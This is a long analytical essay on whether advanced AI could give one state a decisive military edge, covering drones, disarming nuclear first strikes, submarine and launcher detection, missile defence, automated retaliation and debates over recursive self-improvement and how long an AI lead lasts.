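Drones do much better on reliability because armies use them every day against an enemy who is trying to stop them. That experience does not always transfer. American Switchblade drones, for example, performed poorly in Ukraine because their makers had not tested them against such heavy jamming. A swarm of thousands would be a new weapon, and there is much less evidence of its reliability than of the FPV drone's.

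Drones easily pass the speed test. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But a rival can move just as fast, and can often copy the hardware before the first side has equipped its whole army. Drones also resist countermeasures poorly, because rivals can develop those quickly too. Repeated changes have kept FPV drones deadly despite jammers and nets, but no version has held its advantage long enough to win the war.

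Drones have been more useful for resisting demands than for imposing them. They helped Ukraine avoid defeat by a larger army and helped Iran hold out against a much stronger one. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, observes that new technologies rarely create an immediate, lasting change in who can take and hold territory. A government that wants to rule a captured city still needs soldiers there, and the defeated side can attack them with drones from a few streets away.

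## Destroying a nuclear arsenal before it can answer

A disarming first strike would have to destroy the missiles on submarines at sea. Drones cannot reach those submarines, and neither a disease nor malware would destroy the missiles. Such a strike is harder to achieve than anything considered so far, but if it worked, it would give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage.

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s. The article condenses the long blog analysis that also described American nuclear primacy in the 1950s. Pimpale says an attacker must do six things at once. It must keep the defender from launching on warning, which means firing while the attacker's missiles are still in the air. It must destroy the defender's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever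 survives. Its leaders must also overcome the nuclear taboo, their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale thinks these goals have been unachievable because of cost, not physics, and that AI will cut the cost.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect deterrence to hold. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they said that an attacker has to find every weapon at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender only has to keep a few hidden. They are much less confident that deterrence would hold if AI went from subhuman to superhuman ability within weeks or months.

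### Why the ocean hides submarines

Radar and radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a satellite cannot search for a submerged submarine the way it searches for a truck. Sound travels much farther, so navies listen for submarines with passive sonar, or send out sound and wait for an echo with active sonar. But the sea is noisy, commercial shipping is making it noisier, and designers have spent decades quietening submarines' propellers, hulls and machinery. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either having detected the other.

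Active sonar can find even a silent submarine, but it also reveals the searching ship's position. Pimpale puts its range at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. A navy would need about 1,650 to 6,600 ships to cover 20 million square miles of ocean at that range, even if their search areas never overlapped. The US Navy has about 300 ships of all kinds.

The other sensors are also limited. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away takes a thousand times the sensitivity. Ordinary magnetic detectors work within a few hundred metres, and a more sensitive Chinese device from 2017 might extend that to 6 kilometres. Satellite radar can look for the faint wake that a submarine leaves on the surface, but the wake gets fainter as the submarine goes deeper and slower. Lasers can reach a depth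 of 200 metres, according to CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection*, which bases the figure on a US Navy system, but clouds and sea ice block the beam.

Pimpale raises the speculative possibility of finding submarines by detecting the neutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through almost anything, including almost any detector, so detectors have to be very large. One of the best known contains 50,000 tons of water. He hopes that quantum effects could make detectors far smaller, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

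### What AI could add to the search

AI would most plausibly help by combining weak clues from many sensors. Suppose ten submarines are hiding in a million patches of ocean, and a single sensor spots 90 percent of submarines but wrongly flags 1 percent of empty patches. It would find nine submarines and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Two more sensors of the same quality, with independent errors, would reduce the false alarms. If the software reports only the patches that all three sensors flag, it produces about one false alarm but finds, on average, only seven of the ten submarines. If it reports patches that at least two flag, it finds nearly all ten, with about 300 false alarms. Better software could find more submarines with fewer false alarms. But rough weather or a good decoy might cause errors in several sensors at once, and combining them would then help much less.

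Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced sonar. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real improvement, and that this improvement is incremental. He sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. The Hoover Institution, an American research institute, is less certain about the long term and suggests that underwater drones and quantum sensors might transform submarine warfare in the late 2030s and 2040s. Most of that period is later than Pimpale's date, but Pimpale assumes that AI speeds up the research.

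Finding a submarine once is not enough, because it moves. If a submarine travels at speed $v$ for a time $t$ after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

Three hours after it was last detected, a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to follow every submarine continuously, or find them all again just before the strike.

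The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes how AI might coordinate swarms of underwater drones to follow submarines on patrol. However, sending data through deep water in real time remains a distant prospect, so a drone might have to surface or visit an underwater station to report. Small drones also have limited power, and their own motors interfere with their sensors. AI could help the drones navigate and make decisions, but it would not by itself give them better batteries.

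### How submarines respond

To protect its submarines, a navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer past friendly warships, a practice the Soviet navy called "delousing". Stefanick (2025) argues that the technologies for finding an enemy's submarines can also protect a navy's own, for example by detecting the drones and attack submarines hunting them. Winter-Levy says Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right when both sides have similar technology, but expects AI to put one side many years ahead.

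Cold War history gives Pimpale some support. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid microphones on the seabed. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the Americans became much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

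Longer-range missiles let the Soviet Union move its submarines to defended waters near home, called bastions, but the Americans kept tracking many of them there with mobile microphones and taps on communication cables. Winter-Levy says this advantage never made a disarming first strike possible. It was still large, and Moscow took years to reduce it, so a defender can't assume it will notice every weakness in time.

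Geography also affects who could exploit a breakthrough. Cote (2019) observes that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on who owns them, who is hunting them and where. American submarines use the open Atlantic and Pacific, so a Chinese attacker would have to search both oceans. An American attacker would know roughly where to look for Chinese submarines, but those waters are full of Chinese ships and sensors.

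### Mobile launchers

Pimpale considers mobile launchers easier to find than submarines because the launchers are large trucks on roads. Radar satellites can see through clouds and at night, and even commercial ones can now pick out a moving truck. A radar satellite currently passes over a given area roughly every half hour. Starting in 2028, the United States plans to launch a constellation that would watch moving vehicles almost continuously.

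As with a submarine, the area where a mobile launcher might be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can get up to 30 kilometres away in half an hour, which gives an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, though it has to stay near roads. If satellites pass every five minutes, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometres, one thirty-sixth of the size. AI could shrink it further by sorting through more images and radio intercepts than human analysts could read, and by learning which roads and hiding places the crews prefer. A smaller area matters because an attacker that doesn't know exactly where a launcher is has to bombard everywhere it might be.

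Crews can also drive faster. A 20 percent increase in speed enlarges the search area by 44 percent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani draw other responses, many of them cheap, from Thomas MacDonald's *Tracking mobile missiles*. Crews can hide under bridges or netting and move when no satellite is overhead. Their government can build decoys that look and behave like launchers. With four decoys for each of 100 launchers, the attacker has 500 vehicles to follow and perhaps destroy. In a war, the defender could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage.

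Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and opaque fabric on top of it blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a defender could install both along remote roads within weeks or months. The attacker might then develop satellites that detect engine exhaust leaking from these tunnels. The defender could seal and ventilate the tunnels, run other heavy trucks through them, or power the launchers from an electric rail. By then, he argues, the defender would have turned a cheap and flexible weapon into an expensive network of shelters.

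That would be a real burden for Russia or China. But the launchers are meant to survive, and Pimpale concedes that many plausibly would in a fully protected network. His case against mobile launchers is therefore strongest if the attacker strikes before the defender has installed the netting.

### The chance that nothing survives

The earlier calculation considered only 100 launchers. Now suppose the defender also has 10 submarines, and the attacker destroys each submarine with a probability of 95 percent and each launcher with a probability of 99 percent, far better than any state could expect today. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

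$$0.95^{10} \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.22$$

So the attacker would have a 78 percent chance of leaving something that can fire back. On average only one launcher and half a submarine would survive, but by Pimpale's figures a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles with up to 8 warheads each. Even a low probability that a single weapon survives could deter an attack, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

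Real outcomes would not be independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, one method would find either all the submarines or none, and another would do the same for the launchers. With the same probabilities as before, the chance of complete success would rise from 22 percent to about 94 percent. The average number of survivors would stay the same, but they would be concentrated in fewer cases. In one case out of twenty, all ten submarines would escape and could retaliate with perhaps a thousand warheads.

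AI might make this all-or-nothing case more likely, because the attacker would probably use the same software to find every target, and a decoy that fools it once might fool it everywhere. The attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its 95 percent figure was correct, since a mistaken belief about how the submarines behave could affect both the search and the tests of it.

### Golden Dome and the odds of interception

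A missile shield would let an attacker miss a few targets. The present American system for stopping long-range missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If the operators fire four at each warhead, they can engage only 11. Each warhead then has a 4.1 percent chance of getting through, so the chance of stopping all 11 is

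$$(1 - 0.45^4)^{11} \approx 0.63$$

This also assumes that each interceptor fails independently of the others. If all four interceptors chase the same decoy or share a faulty part, firing four is no better than firing one. The chance of stopping all 11 warheads then falls to $0.55^{11}$, or about 0.1 percent.

Even this small system of 44 interceptors would help against launchers. If each surviving launcher fires a single warhead, the chance that the attacker suffers no nuclear explosion rises from 22 to 57 percent. If each missile carries three warheads, the chance rises to 53 percent instead. It cannot exceed 60 percent without better submarine hunting, because one surviving submarine would overwhelm the interceptors.

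President Trump's Golden Dome programme is supposed to build a much larger shield, partly in space. An interceptor already in orbit could hit a missile while its engine is still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But orbiting interceptors keep moving around the Earth, so nearly all of them are too far away when a missile takes off. Pimpale reckons it might take 10,000 interceptors to stop one missile, and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that stopping a rapid salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles would take about 16,000. The number depends heavily on how long the missile's engine burns and how quickly the interceptor can react.

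Cost estimates for a missile shield vary widely. In May 2025 Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Winter-Levy mentioned an unofficial figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a shield that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

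Pimpale thinks 100,000 interceptors could cost about $20 billion. He assumes that each weighs a tonne, that new reusable rockets cut the launch price to $100 a kilogram, and that AI and mass production cut the cost of building each one to $100,000. The same constellation would cost $250 billion to $300 billion using the current launch price he gives, $1,600 a kilogram, and the 1988 estimate for a similar programme, adjusted for inflation. Interceptors in low orbits would also need replacing every few years.

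A superpower could afford even $300 billion over several years, so cost alone does not refute him. The salvo problem is a stronger objection, because a submarine with 16 missiles could fire more than a shield designed for ten can stop. More interceptors would come into range as they orbited the Earth, which would help if the submarine fired slowly, but the calculation already assumes that every interceptor hits.

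### Decoys and ways around a shield

Ground-based interceptors would target any warheads that got past the interceptors in space. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million, and designers could fit each one with several small kill vehicles, the parts that strike the warheads. At the present accuracy of 55 percent, using nine kill vehicles against each of 100 warheads would give a 93 percent chance of stopping them all. This would take 900 kill vehicles, which is plausible at the prices he expects.

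Decoys increase the number of kill vehicles the defender needs. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. If the enemy releases ten convincing decoys with each warhead, the defender has 1,100 objects to hit and needs 9,900 kill vehicles for the same odds. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys by combining radar and heat readings. Pimpale also suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy off course more than a heavy warhead. Winter-Levy replies that the software would need reliable data about enemy decoys, and that rivals can hide their decoys or mislead observers during missile tests. The defender would not find out whether these methods work until a war.

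A nuclear power can also choose a weapon that doesn't fly through space. Cruise missiles fly low, and hypersonic gliders manoeuvre. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal cities. Winter-Levy also raises the possibility that a state could place small nuclear devices in enemy territory in advance. He compares this to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, in which Ukraine launched drones it had smuggled deep into Russia.

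Pimpale answers that gliders are heavy, so a submarine could carry only a few, and that sonar and ordinary torpedoes could deal with Poseidon near the coast. Each reply is reasonable for the weapon it addresses, but the attacker would have to pay for defences against all the weapons, and the defender could choose which ones to build after seeing the shield. Generous and colleagues recommend this approach for the United States. They think preparing many different ways to retaliate would be safer than continuing to repair existing systems, and that AI would help find more of them.

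### An attack out of the blue

In peacetime most of these weapons are not hidden. Pimpale says that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons unless they expect trouble, and that most countries keep only a fraction of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker that struck without warning would have to find only a handful of submarines, because it would already know where everything else was.

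A surprise attack in peacetime would have much better odds. Suppose only two of the ten submarines are at sea, the others are in two ports, and all the launchers are in 20 garrisons. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine at sea and a 99.9 percent chance of destroying everything at each port and garrison, the chance that no weapon survives is about 88 percent, compared with 22 percent when all of them are hidden. This makes peacetime surprise the most persuasive part of Pimpale's case, whereas Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly discuss launchers that are already moving.

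That calculation excludes silos, whose missiles the defender could fire on warning of an attack. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, but one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who modelled an American strike on Russia in 2006, thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. A simultaneous cyberattack on Russia's warning systems might lengthen the delay.

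Lieber and Press's plan needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. The United States is thought to have only about 1,800 deployed, though more accurate missiles might reduce the number needed. Loading more warheads and sending extra submarines to sea would take months. If the defender noticed, it would disperse its forces, and the attacker's chances would fall back towards 22 percent.

It would also be hard to build a giant missile shield and still attack by surprise. Pimpale himself says that nobody could disguise a large force of interceptors, and that missile defence suits an open bid for dominance better than a secret one. A constellation of 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would take about 1,000 flights by a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, or almost one a day for three years. China is very unlikely to overlook this, since it objected strongly when the United States placed a small missile-defence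 battery in South Korea, even though that battery had an obvious use against the North.

An attacker could therefore strike in secret without much of a shield, or build the shield in public and lose much of the surprise. Pimpale's best answer is to hide the preparations inside civilian projects. He suggests that SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites might double as a radar network. That might conceal the search for submarines, but not 100,000 interceptors.

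Disarming one nuclear power would also leave the others armed. A strike on Russia would leave China with its roughly 600 warheads, and a strike on the United States would leave Britain and France with theirs. To dominate everyone, the attacker would have to disarm them all on the same day or persuade the rest to do nothing.

### Which side adapts faster

Winter-Levy frames the dispute as a question of whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. The table gives Pimpale's estimates, which assume the attacker has advanced AI.

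| Measure | Side | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Netting, tunnels and decoys for launchers | Defender | Weeks to months |
| A network to find submarines | Attacker | 2 to 4 years |
| A large missile shield | Attacker | 3 to 5 years |
| A new class of submarine, even with AI design | Defender | 5 to 7 years |

He estimates that the whole breakout, from gaining a sufficient lead in AI to being able to strike, would take 2 to 5 years. By these estimates, a defender can protect its launchers long before the shield is ready, but it can't replace its submarines in time. It could still keep more of its existing submarines at sea, send them under the ice or surround them with decoys, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

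The attacker's times look optimistic. Major American weapons programmes take just over 12 years on average to reach a first usable capability. To cut 12 years to 5, AI would have to eliminate 58 percent of the time, and to cut it to 3, 75 percent. SpaceX has built faster than the Pentagon usually does, but it still took about seven years to put roughly 10,000 Starlink satellites into orbit. Pimpale admits that the biggest uncertainty is mass production, which depends on unwritten factory knowledge that AI may struggle to learn.

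He also argues that AI would shift the cost advantage from the defender to the attacker. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender wins the race by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the attacker wins by building more interceptors. But the example compares one missile with one interceptor, and Pimpale himself estimates that stopping one missile from orbit could take 10,000 interceptors. At his full price of $200,000 each, including launch, those would cost $2 billion.

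Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is weakest where the attacker needs no new hardware. Suppose an AI system learned to find submarines in data that the United States already collects. Nobody would see a factory or a rocket launch, and the defender would have no reason to change its patrols. Winter-Levy accepts that such a breakthrough could make the defender temporarily vulnerable, but he thinks armies and governments would still need time to test it and plan around it. This still seems a more realistic danger than a shield of 100,000 interceptors, because it requires one unexpected breakthrough instead of several huge construction projects.

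### Retaliation without an order

A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack can give military commanders permission in advance to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. This is called pre-delegation. American presidents have used it to some extent, though the details are secret. The sealed letters aboard British submarines are another form of it.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to launch automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the leadership, but Pimpale says it transferred the decision to people in a bunker. Pimpale cites a retired Soviet general who said Moscow considered a fully automatic system but thought the risk of accidental war was too great.

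In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think that fear of AI could revive such ideas. They describe a system that would launch a country's arsenal automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals with a coded message. If the message had to arrive once a day and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure over ten years, and so of a launch in peacetime, would be about 3.6 percent. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

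Past false alarms are a good reason to keep people involved. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter to report hundreds of incoming missiles when a caller told him it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for an American launch, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe the warning.

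In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not binding. An automatic launch system also would not need AI, since a timer and a few sensors might be enough.

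Pre-delegation and automatic launch make it more likely that surviving missiles will be used, but they do not protect missiles the attacker has already found. They are therefore a better defence against an attack on leaders and communications than against one on the weapons. They also give the attacker less reason to hope that a defeated government will decide not to fire.

### What a president would have to believe

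Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches based on that untested belief. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI will also help states deceive one another, so better sensors may not bring more certainty.

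Some strategists would not require certainty that a first strike would destroy every weapon. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. The opposing view, long reflected in US government policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could make an attack more tempting without making it perfect, especially to leaders who believed war was coming anyway.

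More accurate weapons might also weaken the nuclear taboo. A 1986 study estimated that an attack on American missile silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people through fallout alone. Pimpale thinks precise missiles with very small warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes the strike works. If one submarine survived and fired at cities, the attacker alone could lose millions of people.

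Pimpale hopes that a state with an obvious ability to disarm its rival would never have to use it, because the rival would give in. A proven ability to disarm a rival would be a stronger threat than the small arsenal America had when it was the only nuclear power, if there were any way to prove it short of war. If the rival refused and the attacker carried out Pimpale's plan, killing the rival's leaders would delay retaliation but might leave nobody with the authority to surrender.

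## Superintelligence as a maker of weapons

Many people who expect AI to produce an unbeatable weapon do not claim to know what it will be. They argue that a superintelligence would complete decades of military research in a few years and find some way past the hidden submarines and decoys that defeat particular weapons. Showing that one proposed weapon would fail does not refute their argument, because a superintelligence could keep trying others.

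Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who forecast an advantage over nuclear deterrents, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says it was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial interest in persuading people that AGI was close.

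### From automated research to military dominance

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner starts with AI research, which he thinks is relatively easy to automate because people do it entirely on computers. He thinks AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027. He estimates that the chips available by then could produce about a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models write) every hour. If a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour, that is equivalent to very roughly 200 million researchers. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading lab.

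The automated researchers would improve the algorithms behind AI. Aschenbrenner puts the usual improvement at about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He expects the automated researchers to work ten times as fast, which would make algorithms 100,000 times as efficient within a year. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from systems already as good as expert researchers. Superintelligence would follow, and it would soon work out how to control robots well enough to run factories.

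*The Free World Must Prevail* applies this to war. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, and robot factories that build billions of drones. He thinks better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors would meet each missile. The earlier objections to submarine detection and missile defence apply to his proposals too, but he also points to "completely new" technologies that nobody can yet describe. He concedes that unknown scientific limits and many practical obstacles could slow all of this.

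The argument has also reached military readers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 people, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and between 20,000 and 50,000 people. The coalition's advantages were fairly ordinary, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with a longer range at night.

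If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Aschenbrenner adds that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate human-level AI from something far better. The side ahead might then win before it had built much hardware, by hacking, threatening enemy leaders with a limited number of drones, or using new biological weapons.

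The claim about months requires much faster progress than the claim about years. At ten times the usual speed, a four-month lead equals a little over three years of ordinary progress. For the same lead to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 60 times as fast as usual.

The coalition had also owned most of its weapons for years and trained with them. It spent months moving its forces to the region and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground attack. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition was trying to free Kuwait, not to rule Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003. The war is good evidence that a large lead in fielded technology can let one side win a conventional battle with very few losses, but Aschenbrenner still has to explain how a lead in research would become a lead in fielded weapons.

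### The conditions in *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, requires a leap in military capability that is very rapid or discontinuous and that undermines a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman assume, rather than argue, that superintelligence would meet these conditions, because they want to show that racing would be dangerous even if the racers were right about what superintelligence could do.

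A slow lead probably would not be enough to make a state unbeatable, though it could be in principle. Rivals would see the lead growing and have time to spy on the project or attack it. Gradual progress also tends to spread between countries, as industrial technology did, so a state can keep up without making the discoveries itself.

If the leader in AI advanced fast enough to outrun its rivals, its researchers would have very little time to learn how to control a system that was changing every week. Methods that worked on one version might fail on the next, and the leader could not use a superintelligence as a weapon without being able to control it.

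### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI companies already use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May. Anthropic says this is speeding up its work, but that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people and might never do so. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The company is not a neutral judge of its own progress, but it has little reason to understate it to investors, so the finding is believable.

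A paper by 22 researchers, which the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, suggests faster change ahead. Some of its tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even then, AI progress might depend on how many chips the automated researchers had for their experiments.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress could keep accelerating without any additional researchers or chips. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the ability of the resulting AI. Write $\varepsilon_{X,Y}$ for the percentage by which $X$ rises when $Y$ rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if

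$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second term is the feedback loop in which better algorithms make better AI, and better AI helps find more algorithms. The loop has to be strong enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

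Cunningham and colleagues measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been about 9 percent, or 60 percent of what the loop needs. As a rough illustration, each improvement then leads to another that is 0.6 times as large, and so on:

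$$1 + 0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5$$

AI would make each human discovery worth two and a half times as much, but progress would still fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call this calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and there is evidence that the 9 percent figure has been rising.

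Aschenbrenner reached a more dramatic answer partly because he counted only people. He estimates that algorithms became about 100 times as efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. Those figures would mean that progress is getting harder fairly slowly, and that 100 million automated researchers could keep it going. But the labs were also buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or nearly 120-fold in four years, and that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. If much of the progress came from running more experiments, extra researchers without extra chips would add far less.

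Aschenbrenner calls experiments the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much from the same chips by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments better and testing ideas on small models first. The best objection he has heard is from his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asks why, if more research effort speeds up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics in the field, who have few chips, contribute so little to progress at the leading labs.

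The gains may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then reaches a limit. For example, software that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, argues that such friction grows as companies add agents and computing power, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

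The distinction between narrow and broad ability matters more for weapons. A model could become very good at making AI code run faster, where a computer can check each attempt in minutes, without improving much at metallurgy or undersea acoustics. That would speed up AI research but not weapons research.

### How long a lead lasts

Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the leader's advantage to keep growing. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

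Whether a gap grows depends on how one measures it. Suppose two states follow the same path, with one of them $L$ months ahead, and their AI's ability doubles every $d$ months. The leader's AI is then always better by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

If AI capability doubles every year, a developer with a four-month lead has AI about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable. An intelligence explosion could therefore make a short lead extremely valuable. But once progress slowed, the rival would catch up unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

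Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This is close to the lower end of the gap British testers found in cyberattack ability. So far, the leaders have not moved too far ahead for others to catch up. The estimate could understate their lead, because it compares only models that outsiders can use, and a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might not release its best model.

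A rival can also catch up by stealing the technology. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American labs were so poorly protected that China could easily copy their algorithms, or even the finished models, so he wanted much tighter security. His claim that the leader would dominate therefore assumes that the labs fix this problem.

### Experiments and factories

Even a superintelligence would need time to turn ideas for weapons into weapons. Under Amdahl's law, compressing a century of military progress into a decade means speeding up at least 90 percent of the work, including tests, production and training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that sceptics such as Fearon and Scharre also point to delays in procurement and production. But the paper also cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who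 answered the relevant question saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. However, AI experts may know little about industries such as shipbuilding.

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would shorten each delay by doing as much testing as possible in simulation and leaving the rest to robots working at ten times human speed. He admits that robotics might slow progress for a few years while engineers test robots in the physical world and build the first ones by hand. The argument is weaker for simulation, since a new weapon is likely to involve materials or conditions for which nobody has much data.

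His argument for an industrial expansion is better. Factories cannot rapidly multiply today because they need workers, and a country cannot quickly produce more workers. If robots did all the work, including building robots, that limit would disappear. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming, every 58 years in the early age of science and commerce, and every 15 years under industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 15 in the first change and about 4 in the second, so another change of similar size would bring it down to between one and four years.

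Two past changes are weak evidence for a third, and both took generations to spread. Still, countries have expanded production very fast when they had to. Using human workers and converted car plants, the United States increased its production of military aircraft from roughly 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling it every year on average. Doubling all industrial output every year would be much harder, because mines, power stations and machine-tool makers would have to grow at the same rate. Aschenbrenner also expects public resistance to robot factories, though he thinks military competition could push governments to remove the legal barriers.

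The side with the better AI would not necessarily win this contest. If factories doubled every year, a state that started four months early would have only about 26 percent more than an otherwise equal rival. A rival that began with a third more factories would stay ahead. Aschenbrenner himself says that China built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that building things is what China does best. An American lead in AI could therefore turn into a Chinese lead in robots if China copied the software within a few months.

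### Weisiger on genius and speed

Weisiger starts with war instead. He assumes that one country has AGI and asks what it could do with better and faster decisions.

He argues that better decisions help less than one might expect because capable opponents avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player facing someone who chooses at random will win only a third of the rounds. His historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about their main target, but if French and British generals had realised this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the attackers. AGI might have found the best plan available to Germany, but that plan could still have failed.

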